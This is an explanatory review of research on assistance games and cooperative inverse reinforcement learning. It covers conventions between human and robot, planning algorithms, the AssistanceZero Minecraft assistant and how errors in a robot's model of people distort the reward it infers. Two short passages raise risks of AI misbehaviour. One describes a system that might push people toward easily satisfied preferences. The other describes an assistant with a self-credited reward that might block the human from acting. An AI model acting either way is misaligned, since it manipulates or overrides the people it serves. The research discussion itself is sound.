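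Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations meant to teach quickly. Ho and colleagues' experiments on showing a task support this, although people often fell short of the ideal teacher. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell gave the example of people who avoid clicking on something they would like to see because the recommender system would then show them more of it. A system that took this behavior literally would infer that they are not interested.

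### Does the human know the reward?

A human in a CIRL game sees θ at the start, but people are often unsure what they want. The essay *learning known information when the information is not* describes a hypothetical AI that asks a person what they really want. The person says money, and confirms it when asked whether they are sure. If the AI assumes that people know their own reward, it accepts this answer and starts maximising money. If it assumes that people have only a partial idea of what they want, it keeps asking questions, perhaps about how they would feel if they had a lot of money but nothing to buy and no friends.

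*Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* quotes the researcher Rohin Shah, who replies to this kind of criticism by saying that a CIRL game has a true reward by construction. That correctly describes the game, but the essay argues that the robot still needs assumptions connecting what people say and do in a given context to what they prefer, and that choosing these assumptions is the hard part. A CIRL robot could avoid the mistake about money if its model of the human allowed for careless answers, but the definition of the game does not provide that model.

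Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the game's assumption of a fixed θ known to the person depends on what θ stands for. What would be good for someone overall may well stay the same, but it is doubtful that the person knows what that is. They probably do know what they want today, but that will change. The assumption is most plausible for a limited task, such as making a particular meal.

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), the human has to learn the reward by trying things. Hadfield-Menell's thesis illustrates the problem with someone who has never had coffee or tea. They will like one of them, worth 1, and not the other, worth 0, and making a drink themselves takes 0.1 off their reward. If the robot assumes they already know which they like, it watches what they make on the first day and makes the same drink every day after that. Their first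 choice was a guess, so this averages only 0.5 a day. Without help they would average about 0.9, because they could switch after a bad first cup. The best robot makes a drink on the first day so they can find out whether they like it, and lets them make the second so it can see what they learned. From the third day it makes the drink they like, and the reward is the full 1.

Chan and colleagues also found that a person who does better alone may not do better with a robot's help. The robot sees what people choose but not how much they enjoyed it, so someone whose choices clearly reflect their experience so far can be easier to help than someone who chooses more skilfully.

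### Do they share a prior?

One reviewer found it strange that both players know P₀, the probability distribution over θ, and suggested treating it as the robot's prior. That removes the odd idea that chance assigns people their preferences, but the human still has to know the robot's prior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that either player can compute the robot's belief because both know P₀, and that the human's best strategy depends on this belief. In Mirenzi and Admoni's teacher-model drift, the human does not know the robot's belief.

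Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calls a common prior a very strong assumption, unlikely to hold even between two people, and calculates what happens without it. Two rational agents exchange messages until their estimates of some quantity, such as the expected reward, are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. If they share a prior, the number of messages they need is at most of the order of 1/(δε²), however many states the task has. Without a shared prior, Nayebi's bound is of the order of

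D + 1/(ε²δ²)

where D is the number of states. A task with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, so the guarantee allows about a million messages for the first term alone. This is an upper limit for agents whose priors may differ in any way at all. People and the robots they train probably have much more in common than that. On the other hand, Nayebi's agents have unlimited computing power, and people do not.

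The robot's designer also has to choose a prior. For a product with many users, Hadfield-Menell suggested fitting it to data. For a safety analysis, he preferred a very broad set of rewards and a system that does well under all of them. Filan pointed out that a robot can recover from a prior probability that is off by a factor of two, but not from a prior that leaves out the true reward. Hadfield-Menell thought the true reward is usually left out because a feature is missing. For instance, a social network can measure how much people use it but not how much they regret using it.

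### Can they agree on a strategy beforehand?

The best pair of policies is the one the two players would choose if they could agree on a plan before the human saw θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that this is "clearly infeasible in reality", because nobody can program the human. They left open how two independent players would arrive at matching policies. One reviewer wanted more discussion of games with several equilibria, which are pairs of policies that are best responses to each other.

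The office supplies game has at least one other equilibrium, in which the ordinary convention is reversed. The robot makes 90 staples when it sees two paperclips and 90 paperclips when it sees two staples, so a human who wants staples makes two paperclips. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone, and they earn 68.3 on average, compared with 69.3 for the best pair of policies. They can earn much less if they follow different conventions. When θ is 0.1, they earn 82.8 if both use the ordinary convention. If only the robot reverses it, the human makes two staples, the robot makes 90 paperclips, and they earn 10.8.

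Here the ordinary convention is at least the natural one, because people who want staples tend to make staples. Hadfield-Menell's thesis describes a game where nothing favours either convention. A person demonstrates one of two equally good routes on a map without lava. The robot, which does not know whether the person likes or hates lava, must later choose between a map with lava and one without. If the person picks a route at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess. If the person and the robot have agreed that the first route means "likes lava" and the second means "hates lava", the robot always chooses correctly. The opposite agreement works equally well, but if each has a different agreement in mind, the robot always chooses wrongly.

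More efficient codes carry the same risk. Filan noted that if the human can type, one equilibrium is for them to write down their whole reward function and let the robot do everything. Hadfield-Menell replied that a person could also spell out their reward in binary by stepping left and right, but would first have to tell the robot how to read the code. If the robot misread the code, there would be no limit to how badly it might behave. An ordinary demonstration conveys less but depends only on the person being able to do roughly what they want, and people tend to make their worst mistakes least often.

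Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, showed how two players could find a good convention by playing repeatedly. In each round, the human sees a new preference and acts. The assistant, which sees the action but not the preference, then responds, and both receive the same reward. The human's algorithm works out a good joint plan from the preferences so far and follows its half of that plan, changing it only rarely. The assistant never sees the plan, but it learns from the rewards which response to each action works best and adapts when the human changes plan.

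They proved that the average reward per round is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that shrinks as the number of rounds T grows. The shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/4) if the players have no prior agreement, and roughly as 1/√T if they start with a shared codebook that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies. Reducing the shortfall to a tenth therefore takes about 10,000 times as many rounds without the codebook and 100 times as many with it.

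The same 63% factor limits the greedy choice of demonstrations. No algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can guarantee more in every such game unless RP = NP, an unproven equality that would make many hard search problems easy for algorithms that use random choices. Particular games may allow much better results. The proof also assumes that the human follows the prescribed algorithm and that the assistant sees the reward after every round. Seeing the reward makes coordination much easier than in the original CIRL game, where the robot has to judge from the human's actions alone whether it has understood the human.

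## Computing how human and robot should act together, from 2017

Even a tiny cooperative game takes a long time to solve by the method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. The method uses a coordinator that chooses an action for the robot and a decision rule for the human, which lists an action for every possible reward. In a kitchen with two ingredients, for example, the human and the robot can each prepare one ingredient per step or wait, and the robot does not know which recipe the human wants. With two possible recipes, the human has 3² = 9 decision rules and the robot has three actions, so the coordinator has 27 options at each step. Each additional recipe triples that number, so six recipes give 2,187 options.

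The number of possible plans grows rapidly as the planner looks further ahead. A two-step plan consists of one option now and one for each of the three actions the human might take, so there are 27⁴ (531,441) plans for two recipes and about 3.5 billion for four. An exact planner can discard most of them as inferior, but only after generating them.

Researchers have found two ways around this problem. One is to calculate how a person who is thinking about the robot would act, so that the robot plans for a strategic human. The other is to predict the person's actions from a fixed model, which doesn't treat the person as strategic.

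### When teaching and interpretation agree

Fisac and colleagues wanted a solution for people who make mistakes and have not agreed on a plan with the robot. The two players could keep adjusting to each other forever, so the researchers look for a fixed point, where the human's way of choosing and the robot's way of interpreting those choices are consistent.

Let Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) be the return the pair can expect if the true reward is θ, the robot's belief is b, and they now take actions aᴴ and aᴿ. The human is Boltzmann-rational with respect to this Q:

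P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

and the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ, θ) b(θ)

The robot chooses the action with the highest expected Q. Its action appears in the human's formula because, in the model, the human sees what the robot is starting to do before responding.

In ordinary IRL, Q depends only on the reward and the environment. Here Q also depends on what the robot will do later, which depends on the robot's new belief b′, which in turn depends on Q. The algorithm handles this circular dependence by working backwards from the last step, finding values and interpretations at each step that are consistent with each other.

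A one-move version of a cooking task shows how this works. A person wants soup or salad, and the robot's belief in salad is 0.7. The person can chop tomatoes, which go into both dishes, or spinach, which would spoil the soup. The robot then finishes one of the dishes, and they both receive 1 if it is the right one and 0 otherwise. A literal human who wants salad chops either ingredient with equal probability. After seeing tomatoes, a literal robot therefore has a belief in soup of

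0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46

and makes salad. It also makes salad after seeing spinach, so a person who wants soup never gets it.

Suppose instead that the robot makes soup after tomatoes and salad after spinach. For someone who wants salad, spinach is now worth 1 and tomatoes 0, so at β = 5 they chop spinach 99.3% of the time. Someone who wants soup chops tomatoes just as reliably. After seeing tomatoes, the robot assigns probability 0.98 to the person wanting soup, so making soup is the right response and the two policies are consistent with each other. If β is below about 0.85, the person makes so many mistakes that the robot should make salad whatever it sees.

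This game also has a worse fixed point. If the robot always makes salad, the person's choice has no effect, so they chop something at random. The robot then learns nothing and has no reason to change. Both fixed points satisfy the equations, but the pair gets the right dish 70% of the time at this one, compared with 99% at the better one.

Different fixed points can also be opposite conventions, as in the office supplies game. Fisac and colleagues point out that people tend to settle on the obvious convention, but the model doesn't represent which one is obvious, so the designer needs a separate rule for choosing between fixed points.

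### Four recipes

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on simulated cooking tasks. In a task with two recipes, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. On the second turn, the human waits. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot sees the human act identically but fails to work out the recipe.

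The researchers also calculated how often the pair would cook the right dish when there were four recipes, which the robot initially considered equally likely:

| How reliably the human chooses | Literal human, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always the best action | 71% | 100% |

A pedagogic human with β = 2.5 does about as well here as a literal human who never makes a mistake. But each robot has the right model of its human, so both change from one column to the next. The table therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from the human's teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation.

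### Calculating the human's choice

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found that the planner does not need to search through the human's decision rules. They changed the Bellman update, the step in which a planner calculates the value of acting now from the value of what comes later.

A plan σ for the robot consists of an action aᴿ now and a follow-up plan for each action the human might take. Given such a plan, the planner can calculate what each human action is worth:

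Q(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) α(s′)

Here s includes the reward parameter θ, and α(s′) is the expected return from s′ if the robot continues with its follow-up plan for aᴴ. The human knows θ, so they take the action with the highest value.

This removes the exponential factor because the human's decisions under different rewards are independent once the robot's plan is given. The best move for someone who wants soup doesn't depend on what they would have done if they wanted a sandwich. The original method tries every combination of these decisions. With three human actions and six recipes, the new method evaluates 18 cases for each robot plan, while the original goes through 729 decision rules. The planner now chooses only among the robot's own plans. The two-ingredient kitchen has 81 two-step plans, regardless of the number of recipes.

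Malik and colleagues proved that their method still finds the best pair of policies. They timed both methods in the two-ingredient kitchen:

| Possible recipes | Original method | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the original method failed to finish in two hours, while the new one took five seconds. The same idea also works in approximate planners, one of which solved a game with about 10¹⁰ states. But planning over beliefs remains hard in general. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* still describes it as too slow to run while a robot is working, and instead solves a special class of games in one round of reasoning.

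The update also allows for human error. The original method assumes that the human follows their half of the plan perfectly. The new one already calculates the value of every human action, so the planner can replace the best action with any set of probabilities that depends on those values. These probabilities can follow the Boltzmann rule, or they can describe a person who usually takes the best action but occasionally picks one at random. They can't describe a person who has misremembered the recipe, because that person's choices depend on different values.

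### Which side matters more

The solutions contain some subtle signals. In one game, a sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, while soup needs one unit of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot starts by preparing meat. A literal human picks at random among useful ingredients, which often leaves the robot unsure which dish they want. In the cooperative solution, the human prepares tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. The robot infers from the wait that they want a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes.

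For the same reason, preparing bread would have identified the sandwich equally well, and the sandwich would have been ready just as soon. Waiting is therefore one of several possible conventions, and a real person might not think of it.

Malik and colleagues separated the effects of teaching and interpretation by pairing each kind of simulated human with each kind of robot, using four recipes and three ingredients. The table shows how often the pair prepared the right recipe when the robot expected a human who makes no mistakes.

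| Simulated human | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, no mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Pedagogic, Boltzmann-rational | 96% | 97% |
| Literal, no mistakes | 74% | 70% |
| Literal, Boltzmann-rational | 36% | 38% |

The human's behaviour made a large difference. The robot's interpretation made almost none, except when a literal robot expected mistakes. That robot succeeded only 75% of the time even with a pedagogic human, probably because it treated some of the human's signals as mistakes.

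Malik and colleagues then ran a small pilot study in which 12 people cooked with a virtual robot. Each had two moves, and there were two to five possible recipes. The pragmatic robot did much better than the other robot with five recipes but about the same with fewer, and its overall advantage could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. The researchers had told them that one robot was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer", which may have influenced their ratings. But many said they had behaved similarly with both, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If most people teach without being asked, the literal human in the lower half of the table is the less realistic of the two.

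### The human as part of the environment

Both of these methods assume the human is strategic, making choices that depend on how the robot will respond, so the planner has to work out the human's reasoning along with the robot's. *AssistanceZero* uses a simpler approach, based on a result it credits to Shah and colleagues (2020). If the human follows a fixed policy, which gives the probability of each action given the state and the reward, then the human is part of the robot's environment. Finding the robot's best response is then a POMDP with a single decision maker, which the paper calls an assistance POMDP.

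The robot still learns and helps at the same time. It can wait to see what the human does next, or start with work that any version of the goal would require. The designer can use any model of the human that outputs probabilities, including one trained on recordings of people. *More Than Irrational* (2025), for example, describes an assistant that must infer the mental state of someone with biased beliefs while helping them. Such problems can still be hard for standard planners because the assistant is uncertain about so much.

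With a fixed human policy, however, the planner can use any teaching already in that policy, but it can no longer find that both sides would do better if the human changed too. In the game of soup and salad, if the fixed policy is the literal one, a person who wants salad chops either ingredient at random. The robot's best response is then to make salad every time, and no planner can get above 70%. If the fixed policy is the pedagogic one, the planner will find the matching interpretation and reach 99%.

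The person also can't adjust their teaching to what the robot believes. If the robot misunderstands a signal, a real person may try a clearer one, but a policy that depends only on the state of the kitchen produces the same signal again. It can respond to a mistake only once it is visible, for example when there is spinach in the soup. *AssistanceZero* cites Hadfield-Menell and colleagues as showing that some optimal human policy needs only the state and the reward, but their result also lets the human's policy depend on the robot's belief.

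### Building houses in Minecraft

Most earlier assistance games had around ten possible rewards or fewer. *AssistanceZero* introduced one with about 10⁴⁰⁰, based on the block-building game Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each of which holds air or one of nine kinds of block. Only the human can see the plan of the house. Both players can move, place blocks and break them, which gives more than 20,000 actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each placement or removal that brings the building closer to the plan, and −1 for each one that takes it further away.

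The houses come from a collection people built in an earlier study, and the researchers held some out for testing. Real houses have regular features such as straight walls and roofs, so a few blocks reveal a lot about the rest. Some work, such as digging out the foundation, requires little knowledge of the plan.

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they lead to higher reward than expected. It failed almost completely. An untrained assistant that places a random kind of block where some block belongs is right one time in nine, for an average reward of −0.78. The assistant therefore learned early on that building usually lowers the reward, and it built little or nothing. The shared reward also depends on the human's actions, which makes it hard to tell whether the assistant's actions helped.

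Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, with a bonus for correct ones, helped slightly. But the researchers warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might keep the human from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

### Predicting first, then planning

PPO has to learn what the human wants and how to help from the same noisy reward. The new algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates these tasks. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the result and reward of every move. In the building game, these depend on a plan the assistant can't see and on what the human does next, so the network also learns to predict both. It predicts the plan by giving a probability for each kind of block at each position.

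To choose an action, the assistant runs many short simulations:

1. It picks an action that looks promising or that it has seldom tried.
2. It draws the human's next action from the network's prediction.
3. It works out the new state and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible plans.
4. It repeats this until it reaches a situation it has not yet considered, where the network estimates the remaining reward.
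5. It uses the result to update its estimates for the actions that led there.

Training uses the true plan of each house to correct the network's predictions directly, so the assistant does not have to discover the plan through rewards and penalties.

The first test used a simulated human cloned from recordings of real players, and 1,000 runs with houses that were not in the training set:

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
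|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human needed 42 fewer actions (blocks placed or broken) than when building alone, and the pair completed more of the house. The assistant did just as well when it skipped the search and used only the trained network, so its advantage did not come from extra computing time during the game. It did need a memory of earlier actions, since a version without one contributed nothing useful in a smaller test.

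### A model of the builder

A robot that learns to help a simulated person is useful only if real people behave like the simulated one. The researchers compared eight models of human behavior using 18 recorded sessions from five people. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan.

Two models used reinforcement learning and aimed only to collect reward, one of them in a roughly Boltzmann-rational way. They predicted people's actions poorly and built far too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. Three other models imitated the recorded players. They predicted individual actions well, but their errors accumulated, and after ten minutes even the best had finished only 41% of the house, while people had finished 80%.

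The last three used piKL, which searches for actions that earn reward but favours those to which the clone assigns a high probability. The version trained on all the sessions had finished 26% after three minutes and 75% after ten, close to the human figures. Assistants trained with piKL models also worked best with the other simulated humans, while those trained with the pure reward-seekers did worst. Methods that calculate the human's choices may have the same problem, because they also usually start from a reward-seeking human.

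The researchers used the combined piKL model to train their final assistant, AssistanceZero. They compared it with an assistant trained to predict what a human builder would do next, and with a version of that predictor further trained to imitate the experienced helper. The piKL model needed 245 actions when building alone, 240 with the predictor, 241 with the imitator and 179 with AssistanceZero. The imitator was trained on only nine sessions of the helper's play, so more data might have narrowed the gap.

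Sixteen people then built the same house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. Nobody knew which helper they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

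Participants particularly liked how the assistant handled corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The simulated human it trained with only follows a learned pattern, even though the assistant's behavior looks like that of a pragmatic robot responding to a teacher. That pattern may include some teaching, since in half of the recorded sessions the helper couldn't see the plan. The assistant learned what a broken block usually means, so someone who broke a correct block to test it would probably mislead it. Participants also worked from a plan the researchers gave them, so the study did not test whether the assistant could help someone still deciding what to build.

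### Learning to coordinate, with a guarantee

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that it will find a good policy. The 63% guarantee that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published in July 2026 covers only their much simpler game, in which each round has one human action and one response.

The difficulty is again the number of possible policies. With ten preferences, four human actions and five responses, there are 4¹⁰ × 5⁴ pairs of policies, or about 655 million. Like Malik and colleagues, the researchers use the fact that the human knows the preference. For any assistant policy, they can easily calculate the human's best action under each preference, so they only need to compare the 625 assistant policies.

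That number still grows exponentially with the number of human actions. To deal with this, they describe an assistant policy as a set of signals, each pairing a human action with a response. Under any given preference, the human uses whichever signal earns the most reward, so new signals have diminishing returns. If pointing at the kettle already gets someone tea, a gesture for coffee adds less than it would if they had no way to get a drink. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and fast algorithms for such problems get within the 63% factor.

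The human in this result is strategic because their half of the joint plan makes their actions useful as signals. But real people would not follow the prescribed algorithm unless a computer advised them.

The guarantee also requires that the sequence of preferences does not depend on what happens in the game. This excludes someone whose preferences change because of how the assistant behaves. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open how to extend the result to longer tasks with a single lasting preference, such as building a house.

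## What happens when the robot's model of the human is wrong, from 2018

In the AssistanceZero experiments, the researchers gave the players a plan of the house. They knew what each player wanted and could count a block in the wrong place as a mistake, so they could tell a good model of the human from a bad one. Outside an experiment, a robot's designer has no such plan and can't tell from an odd action alone whether the person wants something odd or has made a mistake.

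### Wanting and erring

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that watching the person for longer does not solve this problem. In their paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2018, they split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner p describes how the person pursues what they want, including their biases and errors. The robot observes the person's behaviour π and has to infer the reward function R without knowing p. Any reward function then fits any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. More data would not help, since the result holds even if the robot knows what the person would do in every situation.

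Consider again the person who goes to the kitchen and not the cupboard, even after someone swaps the doors. The robot can conclude that they wanted the kitchen only if it assumes that they plan well. Without that assumption, at least five explanations fit:

| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| To be in the kitchen | They take the best route |
| To be anywhere but the kitchen | They take the worst route |
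| Nothing | They follow a fixed habit |
| To do exactly what they do | They take the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To do anything except what they do | They take the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The second explanation negates both the planner and the reward in the first. If −p is the planner that treats every reward R as p would treat −R, then −p(−R) = p(R), so the two explanations make the same predictions in every building. The ambiguity from potential shaping is easier to resolve, because a demonstration in a second building can reveal the shaping.

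A cautious policy doesn't protect the robot either, because whatever policy it follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half the maximum possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues.

Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet both explain the call. Examining Alice's reasoning would show which reward she has, provided one could tell which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

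The ambiguity also matters when a machine can influence people. If an advertising system shows someone a manipulative advert and they buy the product, it may conclude that they like the product. But the purchase is equally consistent with the advert overriding what they wanted. If a robot gives even a small probability to the explanation that the person likes the product, its best option by its own estimate may be to push them towards a reward that is easy to satisfy.

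### Whether simplicity can decide

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. By this measure, the habit explanation is about as simple as possible, because every explanation has to generate the person's behaviour and this one does almost nothing else. Reversing an explanation adds only a couple of minus signs to its program. Both results hold for any reasonable programming language.

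They also argue that the true explanation is longer than the habit explanation, because it has to include the strength of every bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and there is a good reply. People's behaviour comes from brains that have desires and limitations, so the shortest program for the behaviour may well work out what the person wants and then how they pursue it. The habit explanation would then contain that whole program and be slightly longer than the true one. Similar reasoning would also seem to show that simplicity can't help physicists find laws. A "law of nature" that merely listed everything that happens would fit all the evidence, yet physicists have found much better laws by looking for simple ones.

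The reply works reasonably well against the habit explanation but not against the reversed one. The reversed explanation is like a physical theory with two extra minus signs that cancel out, so its predictions are still right. But the robot uses only half of the explanation, the reward, which has the wrong sign, so it goes to the cupboard.

The designer therefore has to make some assumption, for instance that people don't systematically defeat their own purposes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, because no observation can establish it. The robot needs one even if it can ask people what they want. When someone watching television says they ought to be exercising, it has to assume that people mostly mean such remarks. People make similar assumptions about each other and often agree on who is being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest ones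 will suffice, given enough data.

### How much harm a small error does

Under the Boltzmann rule, people choose better actions more often, which excludes the reversed explanation. The rule is still wrong about people in many ways, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person's policy can depart from each standard model before a robot draws false conclusions about the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then allowed the inferred reward to be wrong by up to a chosen amount. They concluded that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

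Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more hopeful, although they began with an equally bleak theorem. For any task with continuous actions, any model of the human and any set of demonstrations, there could be a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose true reward is far from the one the robot infers, with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. To construct such a person, they changed the model's predictions only at the exact actions in the data. In their example, people choose a number between 0 and 1. Those with one extreme preference are about a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose a number in a tiny interval around the one the robot saw.

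Real people are unlikely to be odd in just this way. Hong and colleagues therefore added a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence measures how much the person's choices differ from the model's predictions in the situations the person encounters, and c is larger when choices depend more sharply on the reward. A better model that halves the divergence also halves the limit on the squared error, but halving the limit on the error itself requires reducing the divergence to a quarter.

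They also derived upper limits on the divergence for particular biases, but these are very loose. Suppose a shortsighted person uses a discount factor of 0.8, the robot assumes 0.9, there are four actions, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The limit is then 40, whereas the divergence would be only 4.6 if the person always took an action that the model gave a 1% chance.

The experiments were more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate these players and had a robot infer the pad's position from the policy's behaviour. At first, the robot's model of the player assumed near-perfect play. The robot's estimate improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the imitated behaviour into that model. The same pattern appeared with simulated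 players who underestimated the role of chance, thought only of the near future or were still learning the game. But each reward had only one unknown number, so the tests were unlikely to reveal the stranger errors that are possible when a reward has many parts.

The two groups also differ over what counts as a large error. Hong and colleagues measured the distance between the parameters of the two rewards. Skalse and Abate object to this kind of measure because rewards can be close together and still lead to very different behaviour. If the reward depends only on fast driving, weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are nearly equal but lead to opposite choices of road, while weights of 1 and 100 are far apart but lead to the same choice. Villin and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much return the robot loses by using the learned reward.

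A robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who cannot judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will wrongly infer that the shopper values flashy packaging.

A mistake about which options a person has can drastically change what a robot learns. Suppose a robot thinks that walking through mud is equally likely to give a person a reward of 3 or −3. It sees them take a muddy path and doesn't know that the dry path is closed. At β = 1, its belief that they like mud rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and a second walk raises it to 0.998. Neither walk is evidence that they like mud, because they had no choice. In the most extreme cases, the robot mistakes the person's best available option for their worst and learns the opposite of the true reward. Some errors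 about people's options do much less harm than others, so designers who are unsure may be able to choose the assumption that would do less harm if wrong.

### Biases that help

Knowing about a person's limitations can keep a robot from being misled, and can also help it learn. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a robot with this knowledge can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

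In one example, a rational driver merges and stays in the lane whether they care a lot about speed or only a little, so the robot learns nothing about this preference. A shortsighted driver's behaviour does depend on this part of the reward. Those who care a lot about speed start to pass on the right to gain some immediate progress, while those who care less stay in the lane.

Chan and colleagues simulated eight departures from perfect rationality by changing parts of the calculation a rational planner would make. Some simulated people chose noisily, some believed they could control chance events, and others were too optimistic or looked only a few steps ahead. They used 20 random decision problems with 64 possible rewards each. Given enough data, the robot learned more from an irrational person than from a rational one for at least one strength of every departure except a distorted view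 of gains and losses.

These gains required the robot to know the bias. When it treated biased people as noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored them and kept its prior. In the closed path example, the robot started with a probability of 0.5 that the person dislikes mud, which was true, and lowered it to 0.05 after one walk. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming noise.

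Chan and colleagues used simulated people because a real person's reward is not known, so the robot's answer could not be checked against it. They also gave the robot the bias, which it could not have inferred from behaviour alone, according to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from demonstrations on similar tasks in 2019 and concluded that this is difficult in practice without prior knowledge.

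### Four pairs of human and robot

People also depart from the standard models when they teach. A literal robot, which doesn't expect to be taught, mistakes a teacher's detour for a preference or an error. A pragmatic robot does expect teaching, so it can mistake an ordinary detour for a lesson. Milli and Dragan compared the two mistakes in a short proof that covers any game in which the human and the robot share a payoff.

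Let U(H, R) be the average payoff when human H plays with robot R. The literal human is H₀, and the literal robot R₀ is the best response to H₀. The pedagogic human H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and the pragmatic robot R₁ is the best response to H₁. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Each inequality takes one line to prove:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so no other robot does better with H₁.
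2. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, by definition.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so no other robot does better with H₀.

The inequalities allow ties, and they hold even if the pedagogic human teaches clumsily, as long as the teaching does not make things worse. In the grass and pavement example, if only the robot's best guess counts, both robots are right every time with a pedagogic human and 75% of the time with a literal one. The pragmatic robot's false certainty does harm only when the robot's actions depend on how sure it is.

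Both of the literal robot's payoffs rank between the pragmatic robot's best and worst, so the literal robot is the cautious choice. Which robot does better on average depends on how many people teach and how much the payoffs differ. In Malik and colleagues' simulated cooking, for instance, the choice of robot hardly mattered.

### The robots and real teachers

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected on coloured tiles. Each robot picked the most probable of the eight reward functions. The pragmatic robot modelled the teacher as earning points on the grid, plus a bonus whenever a literal robot's belief in the true reward function increased. The model's settings were those that best matched people's demonstrations in this experiment, which should have given the pragmatic robot an advantage.

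As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. With the teachers, the pragmatic robot should have done better than the literal one, but it did slightly worse. That difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the data show only that expecting people to teach did not help, although it did help with simulated teachers who followed the model.

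One reason is that people who are trying to teach don't always behave as the teaching model predicts. That model fitted better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the people who were teaching, whereas the literal model fitted better for 89.7% of those who were just doing the task. In simulations where 70% of people followed the teaching model and the rest followed the literal model, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot's accuracy was also 90% when each simulated person switched between the two models at a rate estimated from one of the real teachers.

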